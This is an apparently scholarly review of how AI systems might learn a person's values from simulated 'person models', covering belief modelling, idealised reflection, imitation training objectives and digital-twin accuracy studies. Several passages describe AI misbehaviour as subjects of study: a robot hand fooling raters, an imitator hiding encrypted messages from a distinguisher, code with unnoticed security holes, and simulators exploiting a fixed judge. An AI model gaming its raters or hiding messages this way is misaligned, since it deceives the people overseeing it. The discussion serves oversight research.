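In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose correcting for this by modelling what the person believes. In one of their examples, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers thought it was holding the ball. With an accurate model of the viewers' beliefs, the AI can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

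Lang and Forré describe each outcome by a list of features, such as pay and staffing, and give each feature i a value vᵢ to the person. The true value of an outcome and the person's rating of it are then

true value = Σᵢ (actual strength of feature i) × vᵢ

rating = Σᵢ (believed strength of feature i) × vᵢ.

A feature's actual strength differs from its believed strength whenever the person is wrong about that feature. The AI is given the ratings and both sets of strengths, and has to infer the person's values from them.

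Their example of failure is a reviewer who rates code. One piece of code is valid but has a security hole that the reviewer doesn't notice. Suppose the reviewer rates it 1, so that validity has a value of 1. If the reviewer never notices a security hole, the ratings are consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one. An AI trained on the ratings could learn to add security holes.

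Suppose the reviewer also rates a valid piece with an obvious hole, and gives it −4. The value of a hole must then be −4 − 1 = −5. The AI can now work out that the first piece's true value is 1 − 5 = −4, although the reviewer still approves of it. So the AI can recover the values without correcting every false belief, as long as it knows what feature the reviewer missed and the reviewer has judged that feature somewhere else.

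The general condition is that any two sets of values the person might have that would produce the same ratings must also give every possible outcome the same true value. This holds if the actual features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features the person believed they saw in the things they rated. Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. For example, if a child rates stories that differ in four features, her ratings of four suitable stories reveal her taste. Three are enough if the AI already knows that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

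These are strong requirements. The theory assumes that values add up across features and that the person can give exact ratings. It also requires knowing which features matter to the person. Using "goodness" as the only feature doesn't avoid this, because that requires knowing how good each outcome is, which is what the AI is meant to learn. Lang and Forré show that an approximate account of the person's beliefs is enough if it meets the general condition and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true account allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

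A good person model would make the task easier because it could answer questions about beliefs as well as choices. The AI could ask Dana's model how many nurses she expects on the ward and compare the answer with the facts. It could also give the model the true staffing level and then ask which job Dana would take. This works when the AI knows the facts and Dana can understand them.

### When the question creates the preference

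On some questions, Dana may have no preference until somebody asks, whereas the argument so far has assumed that she has settled values that her answers might distort. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of survey questions changed people's accounts of their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues' category of preferences constructed on the spot covers such cases.

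Suppose Dana chooses A 60% of the time when asked "Which offer would you take?" but only 35% of the time when asked "Which job would you rather be doing next winter?" A perfect model reproduces both figures. Because the wording is part of x, her response distribution gives a probability of choosing A for each wording, but no overall probability that she prefers A. The AI could average the two figures, but the average favours A only if the first wording gets more than 60% of the weight, and nothing in Dana's answers determines the weight.

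If Dana has an underlying preference and each wording shifts her answer from it at random, averaging over many wordings will approximate that preference. If she has none, the average results from the AI's choice of wordings. These cases can be hard to tell apart, because people can change their minds even about what a rational choice would be. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which some participants reversed their view after hearing an argument for the other side.

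Not all preferences depend this much on wording. Dana would turn down the same job at lower pay however anyone worded the question, and she would probably refuse a job that endangered her patients. With a person model, the AI can easily try a hundred wordings and see how much the answers change. If they barely change, it has more reason to rely on them, although every wording might share the same bias. If they change a lot, it could tell Dana that the answer depends on how she looks at the choice, and let her decide.

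### Answers after reflection

Another response is to count only the answers Dana would give after thinking things over, as Christiano's 2012 proposal does on a vast scale. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view behind this, that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. The view explains how people can be wrong about what they should want. It also fits how people deliberate, for example when they ask what they would think if they were less angry.

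If the AI asks a perfect model of Dana what she would say after a month's thought, it gets her present guess, which may be wrong. To get her considered answer, the AI has to run the model through the month and decide what happens during it. A month spent studying pay and pensions might lead Dana to A, while a month spent driving both routes to work might lead her to B. She could do both, but her conclusion might then depend on which came first.

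Carlsmith argues that such problems are fundamental. He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn them into an egoist. After reading it, they would say it had shown them something important, but their present self might call it brainwashing. Giving the idealised person all relevant information doesn't solve the problem. A being that could hold so much information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. It might want to fill the world with patterns of light whose appeal it couldn't explain to the original person, who might reasonably prefer a world of happy puppies.

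Somebody therefore has to choose the method of idealisation. Carlsmith doubts that the facts determine one method that is correct for everyone, since choices such as how much weight to give to empathy or consistency already express values. Using the method that the person now favours is no better, because people are often torn about this too and can be mistaken about it. Nor can the idealised person choose, because who that is depends on the method. Even a bad method could produce someone who approves of it, since a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

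One reply is that different methods of idealisation may lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith accepts this, and that the methods could agree on a lot even if they never fully converge. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. Christiano replies that idealisation is a useful guide even if it fails as a definition of what is good. He suggests starting with obvious improvements, such as removing the threat of extinction, and taking small steps that the person at the previous step would endorse. He concedes that even simple steps involve value judgements.

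Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and can treat their idealised selves as advisers with no final authority. An AI could likewise treat a model of a person as an adviser. It could run Dana's model through several kinds of reflection, act on the conclusions that all of them reach, and show her where they differ.

### Is a copy of a decent person good enough?

Some people think these difficulties matter less than they seem. Humans already make important decisions with biased judgement and unsettled values, and a faithful copy of a thoughtful, kind person would presumably decide about as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda, once wrote that he would be fairly comfortable giving "the keys to the universe" to Christiano or the researcher Carl Shulman, and would expect to get them back later. In an online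 debate about value learning, one participant used this remark to argue that if no human is trustworthy enough to copy, no human is trustworthy enough to build advanced AI.

Charlie Steiner took the other side in that debate, arguing that an AI which does exactly what a human would do has failed. In his view, people can't reliably convey their values through text, and copying their behaviour, even on moral questions, doesn't prepare an AI for the range of things it might one day be able to do. A copy of Christiano, for example, would probably keep working on AI alignment, which might be useful but would leave the original problem for the copy to solve.

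Steiner separates several things people mean when they say a system generalises well from human answers. The system might predict answers to more questions like those it has seen, or to new kinds of questions. It might also give better answers than the people who supplied the data, as a program can learn a video game from mediocre players and then beat them. A perfect person model predicts answers of every kind but never improves on them. To improve on Dana's answers, the AI has to know which parts of them are mistakes, so it again faces the problem of separating her values from her planner.

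The reply in the debate was that the AI could ask people for help. It would list every reasonable way to extend their answers, invent cases on which these extensions disagree, and ask people about those cases until few possibilities remained. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of questions, but Steiner worries that such cases will tend to be the ones people find hardest. People may answer confidently anyway, and the AI would treat a poor answer as strong evidence.

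Steiner has also asked whether imitations of people could help with value learning in ways other than standing in for people. One idea is to use their answers to train a different kind of AI that thinks about the world in terms people understand. Another is to adjust the imitation's internal settings. Researchers can get more trees from an image generator by finding the settings that correspond to trees and turning them up, so perhaps they could do the same for moral behaviour or intelligence in an imitation of a person. However, the result would no longer match the person's response distribution, and somebody would have to judge whether the change was an improvement. One respondent preferred the simpler approach of giving the imitation plenty of time and an internet connection and asking it to do alignment research.

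### Plans the person doesn't understand

A perfect copy also shares the limits of the person's knowledge. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, applies this objection to the approval-directed agents that Christiano proposed, and credits the objection to a 2018 essay by Abram Demski. (IDA is a family of training methods that Christiano hoped would produce such agents.) A learned copy of the overseer has to rate each of the agent's plans before anyone can see the results. If the AI is inventing new technology, some of its plans will involve concepts that no present-day person has, and the copy's ratings of those plans would be guesses.

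A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated person can follow. The AI must have built its new concepts out of others, some of which should be closer to what the person knows. Such explanations would let the simulated person judge more plans. But a simulated person who has spent years learning new physics is no longer a model of the present-day person, and their values may have changed, as Carlsmith's examples suggest.

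Byrnes suggests that people sometimes do a version of this themselves. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and wants his approval. But Alex won't trick Hugh to get it, because the Hugh in Alex's imagination disapproves of the trick as soon as Alex thinks of it. This imagined Hugh doesn't need to understand Alex's work. In the comments, Byrnes adds that a string theorist might base daily conduct on what Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could assess string theory. A copy of Dana might likewise be able to judge whether the AI is being honest with her even when the copy can't judge a plan's technical merits.

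Another commenter objected that nothing corrects the imagined person if their approval drifts from what is good. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution and offers the analogy only as a starting point for further work. Judging conduct also requires an accurate description of the plan. Dana's copy would reject a plan it recognised as deceiving her, but if only the AI understands the plan, the copy has to rely on the AI's description of it.

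## How is a person model trained, and what does each training goal leave out?

Even with a perfect copy of Dana, the AI would still have to work out what she values. In practice, developers have only a limited record of her answers and a learning system that improves whatever score they give it. Taylor and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone can define a measurable score that rises whenever the imitation of a person gets better. Without one, a system may raise its score in ways that have little to do with the person. Theorists have mostly considered two kinds of score, one that rewards the system for fooling a judge and one that rewards it for assigning high probability to what the person actually said.

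### Fooling a distinguisher

In adversarial training, a program called the distinguisher classifies each answer as written by the person or by the imitator. Training rewards the imitator when the distinguisher is wrong. Both programs learn during training, so the imitator has to correct each fault that the distinguisher learns to detect.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a case where a distinguisher can easily detect poor imitation. Suppose a person always solves the Sudoku puzzles they receive, but the imitator can't. The distinguisher only has to check that each row, column and box contains every digit once, which is much easier than solving the puzzle. Any wrong grid identifies the imitator, so developers can tell from the distinguisher's success that the imitation is poor.

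The method fails when the distinguisher can't detect a difference. Taylor and colleagues point out that a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content would train the imitator only to write grammatical answers. A cleverer distinguisher doesn't always help. Suppose a person draws cats, and the imitator produces similar pictures but hides a message in the last binary digit of each colour value. Those digits look random in an ordinary picture, and if the message is encrypted, they still look random to anyone without the key, however intelligent. The imitator then gets a perfect score even though the person never hid a message.

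### Scoring the real answer

The other approach needs no judge. The imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's actual answer. Hiding messages in pictures lowers this score, because any extra probability assigned to doctored pictures leaves less for real ones.

If developers could ask Dana about her two job offers many times, the model's average score would approach

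Σᵧ p(y|x) · ln q(y|x).

This is highest when q equals p. A scoring rule that rewards reporting the true probabilities in this way is called proper. Dana says A with probability 0.6, so a perfect model averages −0.673 and a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 averages −0.696. The gap of 0.023 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from one distribution to the other:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵧ p(y|x) · ln [p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

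KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that training a model to give real text a high log-probability is equivalent to minimising KL(human‖model).

For a single well-defined question, then, log-probability comes close to what Taylor and colleagues asked for, but it doesn't show how good the model is in absolute terms. A score of about −0.69 could come from a nearly perfect model of someone who wavers as Dana does, or from a model that assigns each offer a probability of 0.5 when the person has already made up her mind. To tell these apart, developers would have to know how much the person's answers vary. The distinguisher in the Sudoku case detects an incompetent imitator without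 knowing this.

Calculating the probability of the real answer can also be hard, even when imitation is easy. Suppose a person answers by multiplying two large prime numbers. An imitator can do the same in a moment, but working out whether a given number is such a product may require factoring it. Ordinary language models avoid this problem because they calculate a probability for each piece of text as they go. It returns when a model writes out some reasoning, z, before it answers. Many different pieces of reasoning could lead to the same answer, and nobody can average over all of them. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, instead train the model to raise a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability:

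ln q(y|x) ≥ average over z of ln q(y|x, z).

If half of the model's lines of reasoning give the real answer a probability of 0.8 and the other half give it 0.2, the true log-probability is ln 0.5, or −0.69, while the bound is −0.92. Raising the bound favours reasoning that makes people's real answers more likely.

### When no exact copy is possible

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. KL(person‖model) heavily penalizes leaving out answers that the person gives. If Dana says "neither" one time in fifty and the model gives "neither" a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite. But giving 1% of the probability to answers Dana would never give adds only about 0.01 nats, so training does little to remove rare but serious errors.

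KL(model‖person), by contrast, is infinite if the model ever gives an answer that Dana never would. But a model that always outputs A, and so leaves out B entirely, gets a moderate 0.51 nats.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives an example in which the standard measures of imitation favour a useless result. A human is training a robot to stack blocks. The human stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks over the pile the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock over the pile almost exactly as the human does, so the measures favour knocking it over.

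| What the robot does | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | ln 20, about 3.0 nats | Infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | Infinite | Infinite |
| Sometimes fails, sometimes stacks slowly | Infinite | Infinite |

If the robot always fails, KL(robot‖human) is ln(1/0.05), or ln 20, because the human fails 5% of the time. Any slow success makes it infinite, because the human never stacks slowly. KL(human‖robot) can't rank the options because it is infinite for all of them: the robot never does the fast stacking that the human does 95% of the time. Developers could avoid the infinities by giving every outcome at least a tiny probability. The penalty for the missing fast stacks would then be the same for every option, and the rest of the score would again favour failing.

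Adversarial training leads to the same result. A distinguisher can identify every slow success as the robot's, but a failure could be the human's. So the robot would learn to fail, even though the human would much rather it stacked the blocks slowly. When exact imitation is impossible, the closest match by a given measure may not be the most useful approximation. Christiano adds that imitation then loses its main safety advantage, the assurance that the machine won't do anything its user wouldn't do.

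His fallback is to have the machine maximise either the goal it infers from the human's behaviour or a rater's score for how well it reproduces what the human intended. For value learning, inferring the goal brings back the problem of separating Dana's values from her planner. Using a rater introduces another person's judgement, which has its own errors.

Christiano also suggests a repair in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human still has to complete the task, but tries to do it in a way that the distinguisher will mistake for the machine's. Here the human would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt. This works only if both can do the task in some common way, which they can't if the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl. Dana could similarly help by choosing from a list instead of writing paragraphs, but the model would then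 learn how she answers when she is trying to be easy to copy.

The block-stacking problem matters mainly when the model lacks some ability of its target. It doesn't arise with Dana's job question, because a model can output A and B in any proportion. If the mismatch is purely physical, the human can simply demonstrate the task by operating the robot's own arm. Training can also use a measure that treats a slow success as close to a fast one, though nobody has an equally good measure of closeness for written answers. But a model can also fall short because it is too small, has too little data or got stuck during training. These failures are more likely when the target is hard to imitate, such as a person reasoning for hours with the help of other AI systems.

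Models can also be too capable. Kang and colleagues describe how hard it is to make a language model leave out knowledge the target person lacks, or try to solve a problem with a wrong method that a real person would use.

### Prompting an assistant

Describing Dana in a chat assistant's prompt does not train the model to fit her answers. The model can only interpret the description using what it learned earlier, when its developers trained it for other purposes. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, most of it by people. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by rewarding replies that are helpful, correct and clear.

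These rewards discourage a model from imitating people. People make typing errors, reveal what they want a little at a time, rely on rules of thumb that sometimes fail, and leave without saying goodbye, and a good assistant does none of these things. Developers also want an assistant to have one consistent voice, but a person model has to reproduce the differences between people and between one person's answers on different days.

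*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with transcripts of behavioural experiments covering 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The study compared the log-probabilities that base models and their post-trained versions assigned to each participant's responses. Base models predicted the responses better in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 over models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but the gap has grown. For Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

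Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models pick the most common human answer less often than base models do. Post-trained models therefore aren't simply too decisive, because a model with only that flaw would give the most common answer every time. The gap was largest for language and reasoning tasks. They suggest that training a model to reason correctly overwrites the human biases it had learned from text.

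They also tested whether describing the participant helps. They put facts such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses before each transcript, in the form of an interview. This changed the fit to individuals by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The result is a reason for caution about short descriptions, but it is weaker evidence about digital twins, because a two-hour interview contains far more than a list of facts. Someone's nationality may also have little to do with how quickly they learn a laboratory game.

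Prompted assistants can also drop the role, and a better assistant is not necessarily a better person model. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), simulated users asked a chatbot a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who needed help wouldn't know it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in the role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer. The weaker GPT-4o-mini stayed in the role 80% of the time.

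### Fine-tuning on real responses

Developers can instead continue training a model on what people said, usually by raising the log-probability of their words. Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM to write the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. They gave it a short summary of what each user wanted, without the details, so it had to learn how to phrase the request and when to reveal more. They also trained it to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

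UserLM stayed in the user's role 94% of the time in the multiple-choice test. It scored 64 out of 100 on ending conversations when real users did, while no prompted assistant scored above 15. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% on coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did.

Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model less like people. Its effect depends on which behaviour the training rewards. Binz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the model Centaur on behavioural experiments improved its predictions of people, by 0.28 standard deviations, even in experiments unlike its training data.

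A model fine-tuned on many people's conversations represents the group rather than any one person. UserLM represents ChatGPT users in general, and Dana's own answers would add very little to its 344,000 conversations. Training on log-probability also rewards the model for predicting every word, including words that have nothing to do with what she values. She could turn down a job for the same reason with "no thanks, too far" or "that drive would finish me off". A model can improve its score by learning her punctuation and favourite phrases while still getting her opinion wrong.

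### Rewarding the right content

One response is to use scoring rules that reward matching some aspects of a person more closely than others, as *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) suggests. If a person answers with a number, for example, the imitator might reproduce only the average and spread of the person's answers. The sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper, so a developer could add a score for stance to the ordinary log-probability without rewarding the model for misreporting either. However, an imitator might act dangerously in whatever respects it doesn't match the person.

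HumanLM applies a similar idea to language models, but with a judge instead of a proper scoring rule. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides what lies behind a reply into six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. During training, the model reads a user's profile and a text such as a news story, then describes the user's likely state on one dimension, such as "empathy towards the victims". The judge, a second language model, compares several descriptions with the user's real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. HumanLM learns to produce descriptions and full replies that score highly. When it later simulates someone, it reasons about these states before writing the reply.

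Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, political comments and work emails. A judge scored how well each simulated reply matched the key points of the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100. The same model averaged 9.5 without this training and 6.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. On average, HumanLM beat the best alternative for each dataset by 16.3%. In a separate study, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated replies. HumanLM's reply was the most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two.

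These gains start from a low base, and a model that scores 13 still misses most of what people said. The states are also guesses from the text of a reply. If Dana writes that she wants offer A because she thinks an ambitious nurse should, HumanLM's training would reward the stance "wants A". Naming a dimension "value" doesn't remove the gap between her answers and her values.

Rewards for similarity also don't favour the right probabilities. Suppose Dana says A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a model earns one point whenever its answer matches hers. A faithful copy matches her with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always says A matches her with probability 0.6. The reward therefore favours the model that leaves out her uncertainty. In practice, training may stop well short of this extreme, but it pushes in that direction.

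Gandhi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on everyday conversations. When they trained models using a small language model to judge how well each reply covered the meaning of the real one, the judge's scores rose steadily. But the average log-probability of people's real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model reasoned first. Fine-tuning on the real replies raised it to −1.72, and the method that rewards reasoning for making real replies more likely raised it to −1.24. The judge-trained models wrote long, over-polite replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, and offered several possible replies in brackets. When two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with real ones, the judge-trained models never won, while the best log-probability model won about half the time.

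This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found ordinary fine-tuning the worst method. The results differ partly because each team measured something close to what its preferred method optimises. The judge's strength matters too. Gandhi and colleagues used a judge with only three billion parameters, and the same tricks worked less well on a much stronger one.

### Fooling a fixed judge

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, return to the idea behind adversarial training, with a large language model as the distinguisher. The judge sees a user's history and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply looks more like the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

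(min{s, 5} − 1) / 6.

The simulator gains nothing from scores above 5. Wang and colleagues added this cap because early versions learned to look more human to the judge than the real person did. Unlike the distinguisher in full adversarial training, the judge doesn't learn, so a simulator can keep exploiting any weakness it finds.

In a test, 360 people compared simulated replies with real ones. When the model was trained with the new reward, they picked the simulated reply 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit comments. When it was trained on similarity, they did so 50% and 52% of the time, so the new reward helped only in chatbot conversations.

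A rate of 57% also isn't better than 50% if the aim is a faithful copy. Kang and colleagues make this point about a well-known experiment in which judges took a language model for the human 70% of the time. The judges could tell the two apart quite well but gave them the wrong labels. A model can get this result by always giving the most typically human reply, whereas real people's replies vary and are sometimes odd. If a judge finds reply A slightly more typical of Dana, a model that always gives A will seem more like Dana than the real Dana, who sometimes replies differently. Kang and colleagues propose a classifier that compares whole sets of real and simulated replies, so that it can detect a lack of variety, and that keeps learning as the model improves.

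### Sampling from a mixture of people

Kang and colleagues also argue that base models are a better starting point for simulating people than assistants. They call a base model used in this way a persona mixture model, because it has learned from the writing of a great many people and has to continue a text without being told who wrote it. If w stands for the kind of person who might be writing, and their state of mind, then

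q(y|x) = Σ_w P(w|x) · q(y|x, w).

With little context, the writer could be many different people, so the replies vary widely. Adding some of Dana's messages to x shifts the probability towards people who write like her. Assistant training largely removes this flexibility.

A short list of traits fits many different people. If a developer twice asks for a nurse in her thirties who lives near a hospital, the model might produce a mother of two the first time and someone with no children the second. Both fit the description, so neither is a mistake. To keep simulating one person, the developer has to add each new detail to the context or begin with a long life story. Otherwise, an AI that asks the simulated nurse ten questions could be collecting answers from ten different people.

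Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their assistant versions on five collections of conversations. In one travel-planning exercise, the user had a private list of ten preferences, and the other speaker began by asking how the user was. In the user's role, the human and the base model both said they were well and thanked the speaker, while the assistant version immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and Covid precautions. Kang and colleagues also measured how closely the overall distribution of model replies matched that of human replies, with a score of 1 meaning the two were indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three of the collections, and assistant versions scored much lower.

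However, Naous and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter base model, before any fine-tuning, was worse at predicting real users' messages than its assistant version. Both teams used conversations from the same public collection, but they tested different sets of models and formatted the conversations differently. A base model may be especially sensitive to formatting because it continues whatever kind of document the prompt resembles.

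Base models also wander off topic and lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues address this with a tandem model, in which the base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant model chooses one without changing it. The tandem kept nearly all of the base model's variety. In conversations about bookings, its sequences of requests, answers and confirmations also resembled people's more closely than those of any single model they tested.

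The assistant's choice could still distort Dana's answers. Suppose the base model gives answer A 60% of the time, as she does, and writes four candidates for the assistant to choose from. If the assistant rates A even slightly more plausible than B, it picks A unless all four candidates are B. Together, the two then give answer A with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. To measure how torn Dana is, an AI would do better to have the assistant reject only replies that make no sense and pick at random from the rest.

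## How closely do current models match the people they copy?

Most of the person models that researchers have compared with real people are assistants prompted to copy a particular person. The model and the person answer the same new questions, and researchers compare their answers. The results depend heavily on the questions and on how researchers measure a match, so careful studies of quite similar models have reached very different conclusions.

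The simplest measure is accuracy. When a question has separate options, accuracy is the share of answers that match. When the answer is a number, it is usually

1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (length of the scale).

If Dana rates a job 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin gives it 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. A model that gives everybody the same typical answer can score well on this measure without distinguishing Dana from any other nurse. Researchers therefore also calculate the correlation across people, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers. They compare both figures with test-retest consistency, which is how closely people match their own earlier answers when they retake the survey.

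### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues built the Stanford twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). The first version used GPT-4o. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), those twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In November 2026 the team revised the paper, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and comparing more ways of building a twin.

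| What the prediction uses | Answers matched on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The interview and other survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

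A list of demographic facts is hardly better than ignoring the person and picking the most popular answer. The interview closes half of the gap between the most popular answer and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers closes two thirds of it. (The best prompted twins reach 92% of test-retest consistency, but always picking the most popular answer already reaches 75%.)

The fine-tuned model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, an advantage that a value-learning system would often lack. Even so, it needed rich data about each person, and it reached only 62.2% with demographic facts alone.

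Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, so the twins couldn't copy most of their answers from it. They estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of the interview transcript lowered the twins' accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

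Richer data also improved predictions of personality. The correlation between predicted and measured traits rose from 0.73 with demographic facts to 0.86 with the interview and survey. When people took the test twice, their own results correlated at 0.95. But richer data didn't improve predictions in five games where participants could share, invest or contribute money and their choices affected what they earned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from the participants' by 0.27 on average with demographic facts and by 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

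Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and which values they express, without showing what they do when money or reputation is at stake. Dana's interview might likewise show that she puts her family before money, but not how much pay she would give up for a shorter drive. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

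### The same twins on unfamiliar questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building twins. A representative sample of 2,058 Americans answered over 500 questions in four sessions totalling nearly two and a half hours. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on biased judgement. The researchers put most of each person's answers in a prompt and had a language model predict the rest, which came from the bias experiments and a study of purchases at different prices. The last session repeated these held-out questions.

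The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for people's own repeated answers. Their accuracy was about 88% of people's test-retest consistency, and a little over half of the way from guessing to that consistency. The real participants showed 15 of the expected biases, and the twins fully reproduced eight.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with the same panel. They invited its members back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 then answered as each person's twin.

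| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random guessing had an accuracy of 62.9%, so nearly all of the twins' advantage over guessing came from what the language model had learned about how people answer in general, rather than from the 500 answers. Those answers did improve the correlation, which can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose one person rates their lack of control over life 2 out of 7 and a similar person rates it 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

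The language model is only one obstacle. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other people's answers to each question, together with everything in the dataset about those people, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers to standard psychological questions may not contain much information about how somebody will judge a hiring algorithm. Peng and colleagues also tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any version was 0.23.

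These results are much worse than Park and colleagues', mainly because the two teams asked different kinds of questions. On attitude questions with ordered answers, the Stanford twins' answers had a correlation of 0.64 with those of the people they copied, though the team's method tends to give higher figures. Those twins predicted attitudes from other attitudes and from a long conversation about the person's life. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that their twins' data barely covered. If Dana's interview covered work and family, her twin is therefore more likely to be right about whether she would move for work than about how she would feel about a scheduling app.

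Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether psychologists can interpret a twin's answers in the same way as a person's. Using the Twin-2K-500 data and six other language models, they found that accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across one person's set of answers were much higher. These are easier to achieve because nearly everyone agrees more with some statements than with others, and a model can learn that pattern without knowing anything about the individual. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalyzed the dataset and likewise found that twins can reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differ from the average.

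Zhang and Ma also tested the twins on personality questionnaires, in which some questions are stronger evidence of a trait than others. Being talkative, for example, might be strong evidence of extraversion. For more than half of the questions, the strength of the evidence differed between twins and people, and no model passed the standard test of equivalence. If an AI added up a twin's answers to ten questions about family life, the total would therefore not mean quite the same thing as a real person's total. In a study of attitudes during the Covid pandemic, telling the models the date or describing recent events hardly changed how well they predicted people's answers. That is a drawback for an AI that needs to act on what Dana prefers now rather than what she preferred when she was interviewed.

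### Choosing a favourite chatbot

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to real preference learning. In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. Each person did this four times, on subjects such as a controversial issue or their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o served as each person's twin, using their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave.

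As a group, the twins closely matched the human ranking of the four chatbots. Their overall order was the same when they held their own conversations. When they read the real people's conversations instead, the only difference was that the top two chatbots, which people had rated almost equally, swapped places.

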